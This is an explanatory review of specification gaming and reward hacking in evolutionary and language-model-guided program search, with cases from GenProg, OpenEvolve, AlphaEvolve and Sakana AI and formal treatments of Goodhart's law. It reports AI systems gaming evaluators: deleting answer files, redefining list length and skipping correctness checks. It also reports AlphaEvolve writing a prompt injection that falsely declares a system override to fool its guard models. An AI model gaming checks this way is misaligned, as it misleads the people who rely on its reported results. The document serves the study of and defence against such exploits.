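Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, which does not quite fit their explanation that the force rolled over to zero. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for physical quantities, normally overflow to a special value for infinity. Perhaps the program converted the force to an integer at some point. The account appeared about 20 years after the event, so this detail may be inaccurate, but the rest of the story does not depend on it. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software, an early contribution to what became a separate field.

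Repairing a simulator doesn't always stop a search from exploiting it. William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, a case the model had never been applied to. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

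### Where the locked network belongs

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are one form of a more general problem, false assumptions about the world in which the task takes place. For example, designers of a traffic system for real roads might assume without thinking that the routing software has no security holes. This is a fair reason not to dismiss simulator bugs as a curiosity. But a researcher with a suspicious result still needs to know whether the simulated world is wrong or the test is too narrow, because the remedies differ.

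Only some of these high scores depended on flaws in the simulator. In a flawless one, the twitching swimmers, the vibrating robots and the aircraft brakes would all lose their advantage, but the falling towers and the networks that ate every second object would keep theirs. This distinction hardly applies to Ofria's organisms, since the computer was the only world they had and it worked as he had programmed it.

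On Mayr and Schüffny's account, the locked network responded to the test signal itself, as Ofria's organisms did. Both needed information from the signal to pass. The network in Dresden used the frequency of the tone, and the organisms in Michigan used the familiar inputs. The falling towers and the aircraft brakes did the same thing whatever the tester supplied. The test missed an ability that Ofria's organisms had, whereas the locked network appeared to have an ability that it lacked.

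The Dresden neurons do not leak, so they may have been able to lock only because of a simulation error, such as a reset that discards a small excess at the end of a time step. This error would be similar to the one from Sims's Euler method, and the network would then have needed both a narrow test and an inexact simulator. Rerunning the locked networks with a time step of 1 microsecond instead of 10 would help test this, because the discarded excess would shrink about tenfold and a lock that depended on it should weaken or disappear.

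## Evolved programs that exploit the scoring code

Automatic program repair uses a genetic algorithm to fix faulty software. The algorithm makes altered copies of the faulty program and scores each copy by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes two failures of GenProg, a well-known repair system. In the first, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

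In the second case, the score measured how closely a candidate's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in a file. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the file, and the evaluator (the program that runs a candidate and computes its score) treated the missing file as a perfect match, both for that candidate and for the others.

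Like Mayr and Schüffny's SNR formula, the sorting tests checked the output without comparing it with the input. The file deletion had no counterpart in Mayr and Schüffny's work in Dresden, because their algorithm could change only a table of weights, which cannot delete a file or alter the formula that scores it. A program can do anything its computer permits, so a search through programs can reach any of those behaviours that the evaluator fails to check.

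### How a language model writes the mutations

GenProg deletes, copies and swaps pieces of code more or less blindly, and most such changes break a program. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a large language model to make the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the system gives the model some of the better programs in its population, along with the user's advice, and the model writes altered versions. The user usually supplies the evaluator that scores them. In most of the paper's mathematical experiments, the candidates were search programs. The evaluator ran each program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored the best object the program found.

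OpenEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind. At each step it picks a parent program and asks the language model to edit it, showing the model a few other programs from its archive. The archive has separate compartments for programs of different length and novelty, and a new program replaces the one in its compartment only if it scores higher. Several archives run in parallel and exchange programs, much as the subpopulations in Dresden exchanged members.

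A language model's edits usually make sense as code, so a few thousand candidates can be enough, far fewer than in a Dresden run. The method produces real gains. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36.

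### A cache policy that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' entries to delete. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate had one function that rated the tokens and another that chose which to keep. The evaluator tested a Llama model with the reduced cache on RULER, a benchmark with tasks such as finding planted facts in a long text.

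Four runs of 500 iterations started from the same policy, with different settings for population size and randomness. Two of them produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88 percent of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept every token.

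The cause was a five-character deletion. To keep the k best tokens, the original program used the line

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The first part rearranges the token positions so that the k highest-rated come last, and the final `[-k:]` keeps only those k. Without it, the function returns all the positions in a new order. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a budget of 12 percent, it returned 4,096 positions instead of 491. The surrounding program did not check that the policy stayed within the budget, and the evaluator did not count the tokens.

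Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to require exactly the budgeted number of tokens, without repeats. It now classes any violation as invalid output, which keeps the program out of the archive, instead of giving it a low score. They also restored the missing characters in both policies and ran them again:

| Policy | Score as first reported | Score when discarding 88 percent |
|---|---|---|
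| First exploiting policy | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Second exploiting policy | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV, designed by hand | | 69.2 |
| Best policy of the study | | 84.6 |

The first exploiting policy was almost as good as the hand-designed one, while the second was nearly useless. Their original scores could not show this 41-point difference, because the ratings have no effect when a policy keeps every token. Once the five characters were gone, better ratings no longer raised a policy's score, so the search stopped selecting for the ratings that Poudel and colleagues wanted to evolve.

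The same deletion also appeared in a longer run, which discarded 83 percent of the cache. Around iteration 1,073 of 1,500, the best program rated tokens by the same three signals as the study's best policy, with different weights, and scored 90.7, within about half a point of that policy. This was a real discovery, since the run had started from a very different formula. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it as the best, again by keeping the whole cache. The search did not retain the earlier program. Poudel and colleagues rejected the later one as a measurement artefact and reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's result.

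This time the deletion was in a part of the program that was not meant to be edited. Comments in the code marked the start and end of the editable region, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention these markers, and the routine that applied edits did not enforce them. Poudel and colleagues propose that the routine reject edits outside the region and that the prompt explain the rule. Counting the tokens would also have stopped this program, regardless of where the edit was made.

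The exploit raised the best score in the long run by about five points. In the search that produced the study's best policy, evolution's legitimate improvement over a carefully chosen starting formula was only about 0.2 points.

Speed measurements have a similar weakness, because a program can save time by skipping the work. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to evolve code for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that some of the code did not perform as claimed. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

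### Mathematical checks with gaps

An evaluator can mis-score mathematical constructions, even though they seem easier to check than cache policies because a computer can verify many of their properties directly. A condition may have to hold exactly, or at infinitely many points, while the evaluator tests it approximately at a few. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps.

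One of the team, the mathematician Terence Tao, gives an example in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. Computers usually round decimal numbers, so the evaluator accepted distances that were equal to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices almost on top of one another. If four vertices lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any other point differ by at most a billionth. The evaluator accepted these distances as equal, although the polygon had none of the intended geometry. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest and smallest value each number could have.

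Conditions that must hold everywhere cause similar trouble. Suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of these points but falls to −1 halfway between them. This is the same aliasing that let fast oscillators pass for slow ones. Georgiev and colleagues name positivity as a condition that an approximate check of this kind failed to enforce.

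The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, and the evaluator calculated the largest shape that could follow it. If the evaluator had checked only the listed positions, a shape could have passed through the wall while moving between two of them, much as Cheney's soft robots sank into the floor between time steps. The researchers prevented this from the start by having the evaluator count only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of the known optimum. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

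*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple geometric example of another precaution, which is to have the evaluator calculate the score itself. The evolved program only proposes the positions of some centres. The evaluator rejects malformed proposals and calculates the radius, which is the score. A program therefore cannot raise its score by reporting a false radius, although whether the score reflects the intended mathematics still depends on the person who designs the evaluator.

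### A list with a false length

AlphaEvolve does not let candidate programs edit the evaluator, but they can change how the evaluator's instructions work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

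A Python program needs only a few lines of code to return a list with a false length. To get a list's length, Python calls a function that belongs to the list, and a program can define its own kind of list with a different function. Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible with some property. A program could return a list of three valid points whose length function returns one million. The evaluator's code would be unchanged, and every point it inspected would be valid. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would normally give the right answer, but few people would think of doing this beforehand.

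AlphaEvolve's developers collected the exploits they met most often and built a critique agent, a language model that checks a proposed experiment for openings to these exploits before the run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the agent as effective against common exploits, but new ones appeared frequently during the runs. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Many participants therefore began with a short run, examined its output and corrected the score before starting a longer one.

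The study does not count the exploits or compare experiments with and without the critique agent, so the agent's benefit is hard to judge. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers work for the company that makes the system. However, they had little reason to exaggerate the exploits, and the participants' complaints match what Georgiev and colleagues found.

### Evolved probes for Gemini

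Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to improve a safeguard. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search began with an existing type of probe and evaluated about 2,500 variants. Its score combined several error rates but left out two kinds of test data: jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around safeguards) and long harmless prompts. On separate test data, the final evolved probe compared with the original as follows:

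| Error on test data | Original probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Automatically written jailbreaks missed | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |

The overall improvement is real and comes mostly from long prompts, where the original probe detected almost nothing. But false alarms on long harmless prompts and misses on known jailbreaks both increased, and the score penalised neither. Some of the change may reflect the alarm threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set separately for each probe. Misses on automatically written jailbreaks decreased, so errors left out of the score do not always get worse.

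The evolved probes improved less on the test data than on the search's own scores. A probe's training starts from random numbers, and some starts happen to give better results on a particular score. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early gain in the search came from such lucky starts, so they changed the evaluator to train each candidate several times. They also advise tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and finding out why these lag behind before starting a larger run.

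A companion search was meant to improve the instructions that another language model used to write jailbreaks, which the team needed for testing. In early runs, the search sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model under attack. The evaluator counted the missing reply as a successful attack, just as GenProg's evaluator had counted a missing file as a perfect match. The team reduced the problem by counting a missing reply as a failure.

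Late in the probe search, the best programs began to contain odd comments about ideas like "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues trace these to a prompt that had asked the language model for crazy ideas. The comments looked more suspicious than the cache policies' missing characters, but they did not affect how the probes worked.

### Accidental and deliberate exploits

The cache policies succeeded for much the same reason as the locked network. In both experiments the evaluator omitted a check, so a candidate could score better by skipping the intended work than by doing it. The locked network's SNR did not measure how well it converted its input. The cache policies' benchmark scores did accurately measure how well the model answered, but the model was using its whole cache, so the policies had not saved any memory.

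Neither exploit requires understanding the test. A programmer in a hurry could easily leave out `[-k:]`, and the language model wrote its edits without a reasoning step during the long run. One mistake like this is enough, because selection then favours the program that contains it.

The list with a false length is harder to explain as a mistake. It takes several lines of code that are useless on their own, so blind mutation would rarely produce it. A language model can write them all at once because its training data includes software tests and ways to get around them.

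An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues provides more direct evidence of a deliberate exploit. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that solved a logic puzzle by questioning three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about a particular door. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and the program may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing. The evaluator used cheap language models as the guards and averaged the winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

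Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. The language model writing the mutations attributed this to the guards rather than the logic, and rewording the questions raised the average to $94. The model then proposed a prompt injection, a message designed to override another model's instructions, explaining that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program, which told the guard that a system override was in effect and that it must now answer truthfully, earned the full $110.

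The evaluator gave a correct solution $83 and a false one $110. The false solution would fail if the guards followed their rules, because the liar would keep lying. The language model's notes contained a description of the evaluator's weakness and a plan for exploiting it. Random changes to a table of weights don't come with such a plan, although selection would have kept the winning question regardless of the notes.

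A language model can also be given instructions, but these have limited effect if the score does not reflect them. In another of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve had to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The prompt specified a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. The program in their published example was optimal for all of those values but unreliable for others.

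## Why selection favours artefacts, and how much of a top score is luck

A measured score has three parts:

score = ability + artefact + error

Ability is what the engineer wants. The artefact is what this test adds to this design's score, and it recurs whenever somebody repeats the test. The error is luck, which changes from one measurement to the next.

Suppose three converters each score 30 dB. The first has 30 dB of real precision. The second has 20 dB and gains another 10 by oscillating in step with the tone. The third also has 20 dB and gained 10 from a lucky starting state. A genetic algorithm selects on the score alone, so it gives all three the same chance of offspring. Offspring that closely resemble the first or second converter score about 30 dB again, but those that closely resemble the third fall back to about 20, because they inherit its weights but not its starting state.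 Ability and artefacts can therefore both build up over the generations.

Only differences between candidates' scores affect the search. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score with a constant error still ranks every candidate correctly. If the test added 3 dB to every network's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the published SNR would be wrong, but the search would still pick the right networks.

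### The best of many equal candidates

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average disappoint, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their simplest case has three options whose true value is zero and whose estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With more candidates the excess grows, though slowly:

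| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |

The Dresden search had 300 networks in each generation, in ten groups of 30. If the error had a standard deviation of 1 dB, the best of 300 equally good networks would appear almost 3 dB better than it was.

The excess shrinks when the candidates really differ. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), three options with true values one standard deviation apart give an average disappointment of 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026)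 derives a similar result for scores that accumulate over many steps. Each step adds a premium to the expected best score, which is large while the leaders are close and almost zero once one of them is far ahead.

### Noise and old scores in the Dresden search

In Mayr and Schüffny's work, the neurons started each simulation from random states, so the same network scored slightly differently each time. This hardly mattered in the first generations, because the networks differed so much. By the last generations the networks had become nearly alike, and the random variation completely hid the direction of improvement.

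The random test frequency was probably another source of luck. A network tested with a tone near the top of the band may have had an easier test, because the measurement missed the tone's harmonics.

Mayr and Schüffny responded by simulating each network several times and averaging the results, using more simulations as the search went on. Averaging k simulations divides the standard deviation of the error by √k, so smaller differences between networks need many more simulations. If one network is better than another by a fifth of the error's standard deviation, each needs 25 simulations to bring the error down to the size of the difference. A generation of 300 would then need 7,500 simulations. Mayr and Schüffny report that computing time increased strongly and that the method only partly succeeded.

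Mayr and Schüffny describe a program that kept the old scores of surviving parents and simulated only the offspring. A parent with a lucky score could therefore hold its place until an offspring beat that score. If all the networks were equally good, the best score on record would start about 2.9 standard deviations above the true score and reach nearly 4.5 after 500 generations. It isn't certain that the program worked this way throughout, because Mayr and Schüffny also describe best scores that varied randomly from generation to generation, and a stored best score can get worse only if its network leaves the group.

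Keeping old scores may even be the better policy. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed a very simple evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one offspring. It has to turn a string of n bits into all ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability q, the evaluation flips one random bit before counting. If the algorithm measures the parent again at each comparison, it remains efficient only at very low noise rates, of the order of log(n)/n². If it keeps the parent's first score and mutation changes one bit at a time, the expected number of steps is at most about

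(1 + q) · n² / (1 − q)²

For 100 bits and noise in half of all evaluations, that is 60,000 steps, compared with a bound of 10,000 without noise. Measuring a good parent repeatedly gives it many chances to score badly and be replaced by a worse offspring. A parent with a falsely high score blocks the search only until some offspring really is that good. But near the limit of what a network can do, such an offspring may not exist, so the theorem gives little reassurance about the last generations in Dresden.

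With or without this rule, the winner's recorded score is too high on average. Measuring the winner again removes the bias, because the error in the new measurement did not affect which solution was selected.

### Repetition does not remove an artefact

If a network's 30 dB score consists of 20 dB of ability, 8 dB of artefact and 2 dB of luck, its average over many new simulations will approach 28 dB. Further repetition won't remove the artefact. Averaging can even help an artefact spread, because it removes the noise that hid small differences between networks in artefact as well as ability.

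All 20 of the Dresden runs ended in locked networks. If each run had an even chance of locking, the probability of this would be about one in a million. Even if each run had an 86 percent chance, all 20 would lock in only about one set of 20 runs out of every 20 sets. Something in the set-up must therefore have favoured locking. We can't tell what it was from the count alone, since an error in the shared simulator or scoring formula would also have recurred in every run.

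### Why an artefact can be easier to reach than the ability

One argument is that more designs score well through an artefact than by doing the task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that a score condenses many requirements into one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. A fabricated proof, for example, may score as well as a valid one. They argue that a search moves towards such blind spots because high scores are easier to obtain there. This is plausible, but they give no measurement in support of it of how many designs of each kind exist.

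For a search that only draws at random, Wahi notes that finding a rare exploit depends on its probability and on the number of draws. If a fraction p of all designs has the artefact, the chance of finding at least one in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that one random network in a thousand locks onto the tone and one in a million is a good converter. The 300 starting networks then have a 26 percent chance of including one that locks and a 0.03 percent chance of including a good converter. After 100,000 draws, the search has almost certainly found a network that locks, but the chance that it has found a good converter is only about 10 percent. The one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-million rates are invented, because Mayr and Schüffny did not count how many random networks lock.

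A genetic algorithm also builds on what it has already found, so it can reach an artefact more easily if a partial version already raises the score. Sims's falling towers gained speed with every bit of extra height, whereas walking doesn't raise the score until several joints work together. The Sussex experiment provides some measured evidence, since the search for an oscillator made no progress until Layzell rewarded partial success, which also allowed circuits that amplified radio interference to improve their scores gradually. Small steps are not always necessary, since the cache policies that kept every token needed only a single edit.

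An artefact can do harm even if a sound design would score higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which gradually shifts a program's behaviour towards higher reward. If a bad output gets more reward than the current average but less than the best output, training can stall near the bad one. Something similar could happen when copies of a moderately successful artefact fill a population, but the paper's theorem does not cover genetic algorithms.

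Wahi reports a case in which researchers measured the artefact and the ability separately. An automatic search revised the instructions for a language-model system that identifies defects, and another model judged the system's reasoning. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects.

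The evidence from Dresden is less direct. Nearly the same search found working converters once the score had changed, so it was possible to evolve them. Under the first score, locked networks must have scored better or been quicker to find, but Mayr and Schüffny do not report the scores that would show which.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law.

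In the regressional kind, the score is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. In the extremal kind, the relationship between score and goal holds in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal kind, an intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them, without improving learning. In the adversarial kind, someone else with different goals exploits the measure or the incentives attached to it.

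The earlier cases fit these categories unevenly:

| Case | Closest kind | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky scores late in the Dresden search | Regressional | Well |
| Twitching swimmers and the overflowing aircraft brake | Extremal | Well, since the simulation failed only for fast movements or large forces |
| Falling towers | Extremal | Fairly well, although the speed measurement itself was correct |
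| Locked network and evolved radio | Extremal | Partly, since a modest false gain would have been enough |
| Deleted answer file and list with a false length | Causal | Partly, since the candidate altered the result, not the person in charge |
| Ofria's slow-copying organisms | Adversarial | Poorly, since the organisms had no goals |
| False system override in the guard puzzle | Adversarial | Better, since a language model had written down a plan |

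The locked network is more exactly described as a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, here the network's own oscillation. They say such causes can produce regressional or extremal effects, depending on how the extra cause behaves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

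How much of a top score is real depends on how often large errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the score as the goal plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the goal's share of a very high score is its variance divided by the total variance. With standard deviations of 3 dB for ability and 1 dB for error, 90 percent of the winner's lead over the average comes from ability. If the networks become so similar that the standard deviation of their ability is only 0.5 dB, that share falls to 20 percent.

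The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and goal can then be negatively correlated among the top scores. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large discrepancies tend to accompany low ability, doubling the required score cuts the expected ability to a quarter. Artefacts seem closer to this pattern than to normally distributed noise, because most designs have none and a few gain enormously from them, as the aircraft brakes did. This is a guess until somebody measures the distribution, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for such measurements in real applications.

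### A formal definition of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the exploitation of an imperfect score reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, whose opening examples include the evolved radio, give a strict definition. A policy π is a rule that sets how likely a program is to take each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward the policy earns. The true reward and the score are a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

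J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_score(π) < J_score(π′)

In other words, the score ranks the worse policy higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Counting both the attic and the bedroom makes the score unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

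This safety is easily lost. The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains all sufficiently small variations of some policy. On such a set, the pair is hackable unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically. Average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward rises in a fixed direction, like an even slope. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

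The SNR of a spiking network is not linear in this way, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the argument still works locally for any smooth score. Wherever SNR and real transmission improve in different directions, some small change to the weights raises one and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable score that ranks some policies above others without exactly matching the true reward's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that this theorem needs and applies the same idea to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Exploitability is almost unavoidable on large sets of policies, and even a finite list does not guarantee that it can be avoided. This definition fits the aircraft brakes better than reward hacking does,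 because Feldt's score was sensible but the simulated force was wrong.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score does not have to lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability alone does not show whether the resulting policy is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues' definition also misses changes like the one in Wahi's example, where the score rose and the measured ability stayed the same. Under a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, a score that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the highest-scoring policy earns less true reward than the reference. Applying this to Dresden with random networks as the reference would require knowing whether locked networks transmit less than random ones, which Mayr and Schüffny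 did not measure.

### When more selection makes the result worse

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a simple form of selection in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the kept answer follows one of four patterns as n grows: it rises and then falls, falls and then rises, rises throughout, or falls throughout.

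In the long cache-policy run, a program that kept the whole cache eventually replaced a real improvement, which fits the first of these patterns. The theorem does not strictly cover that run, because Khalaf and colleagues assume that candidates come from a fixed source, whereas evolution changes the source as it goes.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable optimiser of an under-specified score does worse than existing practice, while a suitably limited one can still do better. Stopping early can therefore help, but only if somebody knows when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method for finding the turning point, but it needs examples with both a score and a measure of true quality, and the Dresden search had only the score.

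## Detecting an artefact with spectra, abnormal inputs and internal probes

The Dresden search had only a score for each network, but anyone who reruns the winning network can record the output from which the score is calculated. Mayr and Schüffny recognised the lock by plotting the output spectrum and seeing a peak of the wrong shape.

### Reading the whole spectrum

The SNR depends only on the total noise in the band, not on how it is distributed. Suppose the tone has a power of 1 and the rest of the band a power of 0.01. The SNR is 20 dB whether the 0.01 is spread evenly over 1,000 bins, like ordinary noise, or sits in a single bin, like a second oscillation. Engineers therefore also measure the spurious-free dynamic range, which Analog Devices' *Dynamic Testing of High-Speed ADCs, Part 2* defines as the ratio of the tone to the next-largest line. This ratio is 50 dB for the evenly spread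 noise and 20 dB for the single bin.

Some definitions of the SNR ignore even more. The one in slides from NRAO, the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, excludes the tone's harmonics from the noise. If an output has a power of 1 at the tone's frequency, 0.01 in its third harmonic and 0.0001 in other noise, its SNR is 40 dB by this definition but 20 dB when the harmonic counts as noise. These values correspond to about 6.4 and 3.0 effective bits.

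A network that oscillates cleanly at the tone's frequency can score well on all these figures, because its output spectrum has one tall line and little else. To detect this, the engineer has to see how the spectrum changes when the input changes.

The procedure starts with two recordings of the same length and window, one without an input and one with the test tone. The plotted spectra should extend well beyond the signal band. In Dresden the neurons were supposed to fire at about 2 kHz, so a shared rhythm could have produced its strongest spectral line above 1 kHz, outside the band used to calculate the SNR.

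A line that appears in both plots comes from the device or its surroundings. If a line appears only with the tone, moving the tone slightly helps to identify it. When the tone moves up by 10 Hz, its second harmonic moves up by 20 Hz and its third by 30 Hz, while an independent oscillation does not move. A line produced by the tone mixing with such an oscillation moves up or down by 10 Hz. The main peak follows the tone in both a working converter and a locked network, so this test reveals a lock only when the tone leaves the lock range.

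The next step is to compare the plots with those of a device known to be sound. Mayr and Schüffny's repaired networks were well suited to this because they used the same model neurons and went through the same analysis. However, they were not a fully independent standard, because Mayr and Schüffny had set the weight of the new term in the score partly by checking whether spurious lines disappeared from the spectrum. To some extent, they had therefore selected for a clean spectrum.

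Varying the tone's frequency should help distinguish a sound converter from a locked oscillator. In another converter, a spiking design that Nair and Indiveri simulated, the signal-to-distortion ratio peaks at 55 dB and falls at high frequencies by 20 dB for every tenfold increase in frequency. A locked oscillator's ratio would stay nearly constant across its lock range and drop abruptly at the edge.

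All this takes little effort but is easy to omit, because standard software returns the SNR without plotting anything. Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, advises its customers to look at the spectrum even if their program needs only the numbers.

### A circuit that told two tones apart

A spectrum is less informative for a circuit whose output should be either high or low. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known circuit of this kind, which Thompson evolved at Sussex in the mid-1990s to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The circuit looked far more suspicious than the Dresden networks, but it could tell the two frequencies apart.

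The circuit could use the 100 logic cells in a 10 × 10 corner of an FPGA. It had no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not measure such a long time.

A string of 1,800 bits configured the cells. Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

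fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · (sum of the readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ · (sum of the readings at 10 kHz)|

so a circuit did well if its average output differed strongly between the tones, in either direction. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by 0.7 percent, and this small difference removed an artefact. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with equal constants a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the search could not get past such circuits. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants that gave them zero.

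The best circuit of the first generation produced a constant 5 V. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input, and by generation 1,100 its output was almost steady for the 1 kHz tone but still followed the 10 kHz tone. Around generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared about 600 generations later. The run of 5,000 generations, with 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per circuit, took two to three weeks.

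### Clamping cells and probing the circuit

Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. Only about half of the 100 cells had connections that could lead to the output. A program picked cells at random from these and clamped them, fixing each cell's output at 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program released the cell, and otherwise it left the clamp in place. These tests had to be longer than those used during evolution. Even so, the program missed some cells in one corner because each had so little effect individually, although clamping all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson settled these cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

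The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson clamped them. One of these cells was vital, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell examined the circuit again, applying single pulses instead of a continuous tone, a kind of input that had not been used during its evolution. The output went high after a pulse of 50 microseconds, which is half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone, and low after one of 500 microseconds, half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone. The circuit responded within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. It was measuring the length of each pulse, which is a valid way to tell the tones apart.

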